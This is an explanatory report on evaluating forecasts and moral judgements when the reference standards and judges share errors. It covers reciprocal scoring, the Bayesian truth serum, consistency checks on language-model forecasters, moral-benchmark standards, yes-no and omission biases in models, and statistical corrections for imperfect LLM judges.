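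To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to predict quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of the month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that prizes would be random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered each participant's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. Reciprocal scoring can evidently motivate people to try to be accurate, but it can't correct a mistake that both teams make.

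The same researchers' COVID-19 tournament shows this danger. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of the disease and how many lives various policies would save. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

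The 2020 result was within the forecasters' stated uncertainty, close to the level they thought deaths had a 75% chance of staying below, so calling the forecast a blunder would be too strong. But at least half of them gave central estimates nearly 100,000 deaths too low, and the agreement between the teams could not have revealed this error.

Suppose one forecaster had foreseen 379,000 deaths and expected the other team's median to be 280,000. In the researchers' model, the forecaster's best report is an average of the two, weighted by how much they care about the truth and about the prize. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they should report about 305,000 (a quarter of 379,000 plus three quarters of 280,000), so the scoring rule rewards them for hiding most of the correction. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had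 sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was usually small.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. An evaluator using this method can add questions on the same subject that resolve early. In the COVID-19 tournament, the 2020 total was an early warning that the 2021 forecast might also be too low. This check works only if the bias is similar over short and long periods.

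### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of *peer prediction*, in which the organiser scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's. The simplest form pays two people more the closer their answers are. Karger and colleagues cite a proof by Waggoner and Chen that this method reveals what the forecasters know in common, so someone who knows something unusual has a reason to leave it out of their answer.

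A more elaborate form can reward honest reports even when they are unusual. Suppose two experts separately inspect a nuclear waste store that might leak in 500 years. The organiser knows that if one expert finds signs of weakness, the other has a 70% chance of finding them too, and that if one finds none, the other has a 40% chance of finding some. Each expert privately reports "weak" or "sound". The organiser converts each report into a forecast that the other expert will say "weak", using 70% for a report of "weak" and 40% for "sound", and gives the forecast a Brier score based on what the other expert reports.

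An expert who has found signs of weakness expects a score of 0.21 for reporting the signs (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 for hiding them (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16). Lower scores are better, so the expert expects to do better by reporting honestly.

The result depends on the organiser and both experts agreeing on the 70% and 40%, and on each expert expecting the other to be honest. If both say "weak" whatever they find, each scores 0.09, which is better than either could expect from honesty. If both use an instrument with the same fault, their honest reports will match because of the fault, and the scores can't distinguish this from two correct inspections.

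### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. Unlike the peer prediction scheme for the waste store, it doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how people's opinions are related. It works as follows:

1. Each respondent chooses an answer.
2. Each respondent also predicts what share of people will choose each answer.
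3. For each answer, the organiser divides the actual share by the average predicted share (a geometric average). Everyone who chose that answer earns the logarithm of this ratio, so an answer that is more common than people predicted earns a positive score.
4. Respondents earn a further score for the accuracy of their predicted shares.

For example, if 60% of people answered yes and the average prediction was 50%, everyone who answered yes scores log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. Everyone who answered no scores log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22.

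People do better by answering honestly because a person's own opinion is some evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than someone who believes it is no. The average prediction includes predictions from both sides, so each person should expect their own opinion to be more common than people predict on average.

The proof assumes a large group of rational respondents who expect one another to be honest. They must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and people with the same opinion must draw the same conclusions from it. Karger and colleagues report that later experiments found more honest answers in online surveys that used the method.

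The "truth" in the name refers to the respondent's sincere opinion, which may be false. Suppose the correct answer is no, but a misleading statistic has convinced 90% of respondents that it is yes, and respondents predicted, on average, that 85% would say yes. Those who said yes score about 0.06, and those who correctly said no score about −0.41. If everyone makes the mistake and expects everyone else to give the same answer, they all score zero, as they would if they all correctly said no and expected the same of others.

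Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to look for answers that are "surprisingly popular", which can expose a common error. Suppose 70% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 90% will agree, while 30% know that the answer is no but predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is that 13% will say no, but 30% do, so the method picks the correct answer. It succeeds only because a minority knows both the answer and that most people will get it wrong, so it can't find an error that nobody has noticed.

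### Probabilities that have to fit together

A *consistency check*, like the earlier one on a loan applicant's chances of default within one year and within two, compares answers to related questions and needs no outcomes. The simplest check uses the rule that an event either happens or doesn't:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever the true probability is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, extended this kind of check to other rules. For instance, rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast, and the predicted men's 100-metre record can't get slower in later years. They note that a failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong. Answers can also pass and still be wrong, as with the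 loan estimates.

In the worked example, the crowd gives 70% to events that happen half the time. If it also gives 30% to each event not happening, it passes the check perfectly, and its average Brier score over both versions of the question is 0.29. The forecaster who gives 50% and 60% to the two versions fails the check but gets a better score, 0.255, on the same events. A forecaster who says 50% to everything also passes, while knowing nothing about the events.

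Passing several kinds of check at once is harder, and there is some evidence that better forecasters do it more often. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested ten rules on a range of models and compared the violations with Brier scores on resolved questions. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy varied widely across rules and question sources. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), it was 0.92 on questions from prediction sites. For the rule that P(A) + P(not A) must equal 1, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. The sample of models was small, and part of the correlation may exist because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

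Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 models' forecasts of share prices. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit available from betting against a model's probabilities. Someone who sold the forecaster with the 50% and 60% probabilities a bet on each side, each paying $1 if it won, would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. The models' rankings for consistency and accuracy largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91). But the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large gain in consistency may bring only a small gain in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

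When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues explain why in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the 40% was right, the change makes that forecast less accurate.

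They tested several remedies on ForecastBench questions. One, which used a language model without any special training, removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The training also used the outcomes of earlier questions. This method removed most of the violations and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement was only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning.

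## Choosing a standard for moral judgements

Most forecasting questions eventually resolve, but no event will settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. An evaluator can still check moral verdicts for consistency, as with forecasts. To check whether the verdicts are correct, the evaluator has to choose a standard to score them against, and that choice depends partly on what makes a moral judgement correct.

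### What makes a moral judgement correct?

*Moral realists* believe that some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, all the raters and the model could be wrong about the pigs, and their verdicts are only evidence of what is right, as a dentist's reading of an X-ray is evidence of disease. Critics ask how anyone could check such a fact. Realists often reply that mathematicians can't observe numbers either, but still make progress by argument.

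*Constructivists* believe that a moral judgement is correct if a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon calls an act wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, raters who haven't gone through the procedure can all be mistaken. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, as with the idealised judge.

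*Relativists* believe that a moral judgement is correct only relative to the moral framework of a society or a person. Raters know their own framework better than outsiders do, but they can misapply it, for instance by condemning cruelty without asking how their own farms treat animals. A relativist would object to pooling raters from two societies, because the combined label may fit neither framework.

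*Pluralists* believe there are several basic values, such as honesty, loyalty and welfare, with no fixed ranking among them. They think some conflicts between these values have more than one acceptable resolution, though others may have only one. John Rawls's "reasonable pluralism" is the separate claim that reasonable people will go on disagreeing. A realist can accept it because it is a claim about people.

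An evaluator doesn't have to settle this debate before choosing a standard. Under all four views, most raters can be wrong, except in a crude form of relativism that equates what is right with what the majority says. The views differ mainly in how they interpret disagreement that remains once everyone has the facts. A realist will usually conclude that one side is mistaken, a pluralist may accept both answers, and a relativist will ask which framework each side is using.

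Evaluators use at least six standards:

| Standard | What a high score shows about the model | Shared errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | It predicts what most raters say | Any that most raters make |
| Expert verdict | It predicts what the experts say | Any that the experts have in common |
| Distribution of opinion | It reproduces how opinion divides | Any that shifts the whole population |
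| Stated principles | It applies the principles somebody chose | Any that are built into the principles |
| Quality of reasons | It raises the considerations that the assessors value | Considerations that the assessors all overlook |
| Stability under irrelevant changes | Wording and order don't move its verdicts | Any that it makes every time |

### Majority verdicts

Early benchmarks relied on the judgements of ordinary people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS in 2020. It covers commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue, and excludes examples on which crowd workers disagreed too much. A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations.

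Researchers still commonly evaluate language models' moral competence by comparing their verdicts with a reference standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate moral competence. Of these, 52 used a reference standard, usually crowd or expert judgements. Only 28 assessed consistency, and 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable regardless of whether they matched a particular answer.

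Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The analogy should persuade anyone who thinks moral judgements can be right or wrong independently of people's verdicts. A relativist could reply that predicting a society's considered verdicts is most of the task, although a crowd worker's quick answer may not be a considered verdict.

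Snoswell and colleagues point out that majority labels can also contradict one another even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters agree that a remark is wrong if and only if it is a lie and lying is wrong in that situation. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the remark is a lie but that lying is acceptable there. Carla thinks lying would be wrong there but that the remark isn't a lie. They vote two to one that the remark is a lie, that lying is wrong in that situation, and that the remark isn't wrong, so no consistent model can match all three majority labels.

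Some majority labels are doubtful. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 items from ETHICS again. In one item, someone claims to deserve favourable publicity from a customer because they sold him a good truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did not. Many readers would side with the models. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers treat their majority as a point of comparison, not as moral truth.

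### Expert verdicts

Using moral philosophers instead of crowd workers may not keep irrelevant influences out of the reference judgements, even though philosophers know the arguments and have thought about hard cases for years. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012). The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they may have been choosing principles to fit verdicts that the order had produced.

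A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a test of framing. It used a version of a well-known problem about a deadly disease that describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were no less susceptible to framing and order than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it before the study.

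These results cover a few kinds of scenario, and philosophers may well be better than other people at spotting a bad argument. But an evaluator can't assume expert verdicts are independent of the raters' biases. If every expert reads the cases in the same order, this can push all their labels in the same direction. Giving each expert a random order prevents this and lets the evaluator measure the effect, although it doesn't show which order produces better judgements.

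### Distributions and stated principles

A single label hides disagreement, so some researchers compare a model's judgements with the full distribution of human judgements. Giuseppe Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), pairing 1,618 real dilemmas with many people's verdicts and reasons. The models they tested matched the human distribution well when people largely agreed, but much less well as disagreement grew.

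The distribution of people's opinions is a suitable standard for a model that has to predict or represent public opinion. It is less suitable for moral advice, because a 70–30 split may mean that both answers are acceptable or that 30% of people have noticed something the others missed. An evaluator also has to decide whose opinions to include, since a bias that all the raters share shifts the whole distribution.

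Another option is to state the principles and check whether the model follows them. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes 150 scenarios in which a model must reason within one of five named theories. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics, which emphasises duty, and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that people have reason to accept. A high score shows that a model can apply the theory, whether or not the theory is true. Principles can also conflict. When an adult refuses life-saving treatment, somebody has to judge whether "respect people's choices" or "prevent serious harm" prevails.

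### Omission bias and yes–no bias

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, define *omission bias* as a preference for harm caused by omissions over harm caused by actions. They repeated a classic 1991 experiment and found the same effect in 313 people. The word "bias" is contested because many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

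Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with language models in several studies. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models also had a *yes–no bias*, a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded.

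404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, then reverse its advice by answering no again when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

| Effect | People | The models tested |
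|---|---|---|
| Favouring inaction in dilemmas about costs and rules | Yes | Yes, more strongly |
| Favouring inaction in everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts | No, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* | Yes |
| Gap between "yes" and "no" versions of everyday dilemmas | 4.6 percentage points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |
| Choosing to help others at a cost to oneself | About half the time, whether or not it required action | About half the time if it required action, 99.25% if it didn't |

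People and models therefore both preferred inaction in the first kind of dilemma, though to different degrees, while the yes–no bias appeared almost entirely in the models. An agreement score can reveal the yes–no bias, but it can reveal only the part of the preference for inaction that people don't share.

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases. Dolan reports that a version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the original model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither. This evidence comes from only one model family, but it suggests that the biases came from chatbot training and not simply from human text.

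The models in that study were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. A model's "no" may reflect a bias toward the word itself, the option's position or rejecting something. Huang separated these by switching between "approve" and "oppose", reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The resulting scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

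Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91 towards "no". Attraction to the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and attraction to the option printed last for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test that reverses the question. But with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but several larger ones without reasoning. Huang did not test people, so these results can't show whether raters share the newer models' biases.

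The choice of dilemmas also matters, because a bias changes a model's answer most when the model is nearly undecided and hardly at all when it strongly favours one side. A benchmark of easy cases may therefore make a biased model look stable.

Huang's simplest remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify the statement. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of these statements, and the decisions correlated well with the model's numerical ratings of the same options (median 0.87). This makes it easier to identify a model's verdict, but doesn't establish whether the verdict is right.

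Calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, like people, were more reluctant to sacrifice someone when the harm was personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge. Some philosophers would call this a shared bias, and others would call it a response to a real moral difference. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests keeping or removing a bias according to how well it performs in the world. To apply this test to a moral bias, an evaluator would first need a moral standard for good performance.

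### One decision described in two ways

A cleaner test changes only the description and keeps the facts the same. Suppose all the raters read that a charity's grant to a clinic will end on Friday unless the director renews it, and that she could use the money to treat more patients elsewhere. Half then judge whether she may "cut off the clinic's funding", which describes her decision as an action. The other half judge whether she may "let the clinic's funding lapse", which describes it as an omission.

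| Wording | Raters who find it acceptable | Majority label | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut off the clinic's funding" | 35% | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| "Let the clinic's funding lapse" | 60% | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The model's agreement score is 100%, but both versions describe the same decision. If that decision has a single correct answer, one of the two labels is wrong, and the model has made the same mistake. The evaluator can therefore find a shared error without knowing which answer is correct. In the agreement formula, *m*, *r* and *q* are all 0.5 for this pair. A yes–no bias can't explain the change, because in both versions "yes" means that the grant may end.

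The result doesn't show which verdict to keep. A second model that answers "unacceptable" both times would score 50% against the labels, but its true accuracy could be 100% or 0%. A person could consistently accept the director's decision under both descriptions by counting the patients treated, or reject it under both because they think the clinic's patients are entitled to rely on the grant.

Averaging ratings across the wordings doesn't help much, because the label then depends on how many wordings of each kind the evaluator happened to write. Across the two groups, 47.5% of raters find the decision acceptable, so the pooled label would be "unacceptable". If the evaluator added a third wording, such as "end its support for the clinic", and 58% of raters accepted it, the average would rise to 51% and the label would change to "acceptable".

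Someone who thinks doing harm is morally different from allowing it can't justify both labels either. They may find it hard to say whether failing to renew a grant is an action or an omission, but they have to give the same answer under both descriptions. If the grant renewed automatically, the director would have to act to end it, and a change of verdict could then reflect a moral principle. To prove inconsistency, an evaluator should therefore keep the facts fixed and check that raters don't take "cut off" to mean that the director broke a promise.

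Two other conclusions are possible. A pluralist may regard the case as indeterminate, so neither verdict is an error, although a model whose advice depends on the phrasing is still a poor adviser. Alternatively, the raters may agree on one answer after reading both versions. The evaluator should then vary which version raters read first, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that the order could influence even that answer.

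### Judging the reasons

If two consistent verdicts conflict, the evaluator has to look at the reasons for them. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). A model could imitate moral reasoning without responding to those considerations, so the paper recommends tests designed to expose imitation as well as tests that confirm competence.

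Machidon and colleagues show that models and annotators can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The three leading models agreed with the annotators' majority on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but their reasons differed more. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

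People's own reasons also varied, which weakens the contrast. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of moral principles that two judges both cited by the number that either cited. For commonsense morality, the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. For excuses, the averages were 0.265 and 0.235. The leading models overlapped more with one another (0.69 and 0.48) than people did. A model's stated reasons may also not have influenced its verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that tested this.

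*MOREBENCH* scores reasoning directly, using 23,018 criteria that 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion covers one point, such as a consideration that good reasoning should mention, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each list of criteria. Models earn credit for meeting the desirable criteria and avoiding the undesirable ones, whichever option they recommend.

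An LLM judge decides whether a model has met each criterion. To test it, two experts separately marked 7,176 of these decisions, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75. The chosen judge, GPT-oss-120b, scored 76.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best judge tested scored 77.5. If models met about half the criteria and the judge erred equally often in both directions, the experts would have agreed on about 88% of decisions and the judge would have matched an expert on about 76%. The judge's score is the lowest of five calculated for different models and kinds of scenario, so its usual performance is probably better.

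Length may also distort the scores, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, and this pattern partly reversed when the researchers corrected for length.

The researchers also checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for a randomly chosen option and another group wrote one for the opposite option. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. However, biased criteria could produce the same result, because the first group's options were chosen at random. Suppose every list of criteria favoured one option, so that arguments for it scored 0.64 and arguments for the other scored 0.44. Each group would argue for the favoured option about half the time, so both would average about 0.54. Comparing the two scores within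 each dilemma would be a better test.

### Do rubrics only move the problem?

A list of criteria is also a set of human judgements, so it can contain the same shared errors as the experts' verdicts. If none of the experts thinks that the suffering of pigs matters, no criterion will mention it. A model that discusses it will gain no marks and may lose some for straying from the point, while a model that omits it, as the experts do, can score 100%.

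Defenders can reply that the criteria are easier to inspect than labels, which don't show why the raters found the experiments acceptable. If a list of criteria gives three points for counting the patients saved and none for mentioning the animals, a critic can see the omission and propose a new criterion. The evaluator can then add it, score the models again and report whether their ranking changes.

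This is an advantage only if someone notices what the list is missing. Reviewers with the same training may overlook the same consideration, so the evaluator should include people with different moral views and ask them what the list leaves out before asking whether they agree with it. The language model judge's decisions need separate checks, because publishing the criteria doesn't show how the model interprets them.

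Written dilemmas also make the task easier for the model, because their writers have usually selected the morally relevant facts. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, which used published scenarios, people rated models' moral reasoning as at least as good as that of non-experts. In the second, which hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. Scoring answers with a rubric can't reveal this weakness if every scenario has the relevant facts already picked out.

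### When a single label is justified

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that, outside extreme cases, evaluators should stop looking for one true answer and instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Their argument doesn't require relativism, because even if every dilemma has a correct answer, an evaluator who can't establish it has no grounds for marking a reasonable alternative wrong.

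The people who set the limits of the acceptable range may share a prejudice. A panel from a slaveholding society might have placed the abolition of slavery outside the range. An evaluator can lower this risk by using a single label only when people with very different moral theories reach the same verdict, their reasons survive criticism, and rewording the question doesn't change the verdict. Torturing someone for amusement easily meets these conditions, but the pig experiments don't, so the evaluator should accept more than one verdict on the experiments and score the model on its reasons and consistency.

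## Correcting scores and stating bounds when errors remain shared

Even a well-chosen reference standard contains some errors, and the model may share them. If the evaluator knows how often the standard is wrong, they can sometimes calculate the true figures. If the error rate is unknown, they can use a statistical model to try to infer the truth from how much several judges agree. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how the errors are related, which the evaluator often can't test with the data. They also assume that each case has one correct answer, so the evaluator should first set aside indeterminate cases such as the pig experiments.

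### When the error rates are known

Suppose an LLM judge passes 62% of a chatbot's answers. Earlier checks showed that the judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity), so it wrongly passes 20% of bad answers. If a share *p* of the answers is good, the judge should pass 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to 0.62 gives p = 0.60. In general,

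true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after the researchers who published it in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction works only if the judge errs as often on the new answers as it did in the earlier checks. Suppose this chatbot's bad answers sound unusually confident, so the judge passes 50% of them. If 60% of the answers are good, the judge will pass 74% of all answers, and the formula will change this to 77%, which is further from the true 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into a statistical model and can let them vary between kinds of output. That helps if the evaluator knows which kinds to separate.

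A similar calculation corrects the measured accuracy of a new test when the reference standard is imperfect. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives an example with 110 patients. The reference labels 50 of them ill and 60 healthy. The new test agrees on 38 of the 50 and 48 of the 60, so its apparent sensitivity is 76% and its apparent specificity 80%. The reference itself has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The reasoning can be set out in three steps:

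1. If *D* patients are really ill, the reference should label 0.90D + 0.15(110 − D) of them ill. Setting this equal to 50 gives D ≈ 44.7.
2. The new test is positive for 50 patients (38 + 12). If *x* of these are really ill, the reference should label 0.90x + 0.15(50 − x) of them ill. Setting this equal to 38 gives x ≈ 40.7.
3. The new test therefore finds 40.7 of 44.7 ill patients, a sensitivity of 91%. The same reasoning gives a specificity of 86%.

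Step 2 assumes conditional independence, because it applies the reference's usual error rates to the patients the new test flagged. Sherwin considers this assumption reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms. Human raters and a language model that read the same text may not meet that condition.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated what happens when errors are shared. In one scenario the new test is right 80% of the time and the reference 90%, among both ill and healthy patients, and the covariance of their errors is 0.05 in each group. The corrections failed. If 30% of the patients are ill, the formula used above gives these results:

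| | True value | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 82% | 101% |
| Specificity | 80% | 85% | 89% |

The correction makes both estimates worse and gives an impossible value for one of them. An impossible value doesn't prove that errors are shared, since the formula can also produce one when a condition is very rare or very common. A plausible value is even weaker evidence about whether errors are shared. In one of the clinical datasets that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, the correction raised a test's sensitivity from 65% to 89%, but the higher figure is right only if the two tests' errors are independent.

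### Inferring the truth from patterns of agreement

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate judges' error rates without knowing the correct labels. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each judge disagrees with it. It then estimates the truth again, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a *latent class model* because nobody observes the true class of each case.

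Such a method needs data with at least as many independent quantities as there are unknowns. Three judges who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. Their shares add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent quantities. Under conditional independence there are also seven unknowns: the share of cases where the true answer is yes, and two error rates for each judge (one for true yeses and one for true noes). The evaluator can solve for all seven by assuming that the judges say yes more often when the true answer is yes. Without this assumption, a solution with every true answer reversed would fit the data equally well.

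No quantities are then left over to test the independence assumption. If two of the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the model needs at least one more unknown, and the evaluator has to get the extra information elsewhere. A fourth judge would raise the count to 15 quantities and nine unknowns, which leaves room for some dependence, but not for every pair of judges to have its own dependence on true yeses and on true noes, which would add 12 unknowns.

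Two judges give only three quantities, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved this problem by applying the same two tests to two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six quantities and six unknowns. Their method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. An AI evaluator could use answers from a strong chatbot and a weak one as the two populations, but the strong chatbot's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would violate this assumption.

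When all the judges share a bias, a latent class model can overstate their accuracy. Suppose three judges respond only to how confident an answer sounds, and each independently passes 90% of confident answers and 10% of hesitant ones. A latent class model will fit these verdicts perfectly by treating "confident" as the true class, and it will estimate each judge's accuracy at 90%. If only 75% of answers are either confident and true or hesitant and false, each judge's real accuracy is 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25).

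Giving more weight to reliable judges doesn't solve this. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates each judge's reliability from its comparisons, and warns that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" if evaluators treat all judges alike. But if a fourth judge in the example checked every fact and made no mistakes, it would match the apparent truth only 75% of the time and look like the least reliable of the four.

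### Asking one model ten times

Evaluators sometimes ask one LLM judge the same question repeatedly and treat the replies as coming from several judges. Zhang and Martinez tested this practice with seven open-weight models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026). Each model decided whether 250 responses agreed with a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 judgements. On the easier of two sets of questions, ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged a response usually misjudged it again.

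A latent class model that assumes independence counts this repetition as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted one in 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two sets of questions) and compared its estimates with human labels. In every setting, it underestimated the judge's total error rate, and its 95% interval for the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts excluded the value calculated from the human labels.

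Their alternative, a *beta-binomial* model, gives each response its own probability of acceptance, which varies around one average for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. A single extra parameter describes how strongly repeated verdicts on a response agree. Estimating it generally requires at least five verdicts per response instead of three. On the easier questions, the new intervals contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were on average 0.53 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator learns little from them.

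The model also works only if the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. In the seven settings where the judge didn't, the model's ranking of the responses was worse than chance. Where judges could barely tell correct responses from incorrect ones, adding correct labels for 5% of the responses cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 0.286 to 0.030. However, the researchers had chosen a balanced set to label, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. The labels didn't help to identify which of the other responses were correct.

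The extra parameter covers only a judge's tendency to repeat itself. It does not cover any error that the judge shares with the human labels, which Zhang and Martinez treat as correct.

### Modelling a bias that several judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores from a panel of different LLM judges. It assumes that each score reflects both the answer's quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. The method separates direct links between particular judges from variation common to the whole panel. It then splits the common variation into factors and, in its basic form, treats the strongest as quality.

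Two versions of CARE were tested on 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small models, and the results were compared with human labels. The largest reported improvement was 26.8% less error than a majority vote, but on the same dataset the improvement over a simple average was only about 9%. On five of the six datasets with categories or preferences, one version of CARE did better than every rival, though not always the same version. On one preference dataset, one version was right 70% of the time, a majority vote 63% and the other version 54%. An evaluator without labels would not know which version to trust. The Dawid–Skene model was sometimes worse than a simple vote. On another dataset, for example, it was right 55% of the time, while the vote was right 70% of the time.

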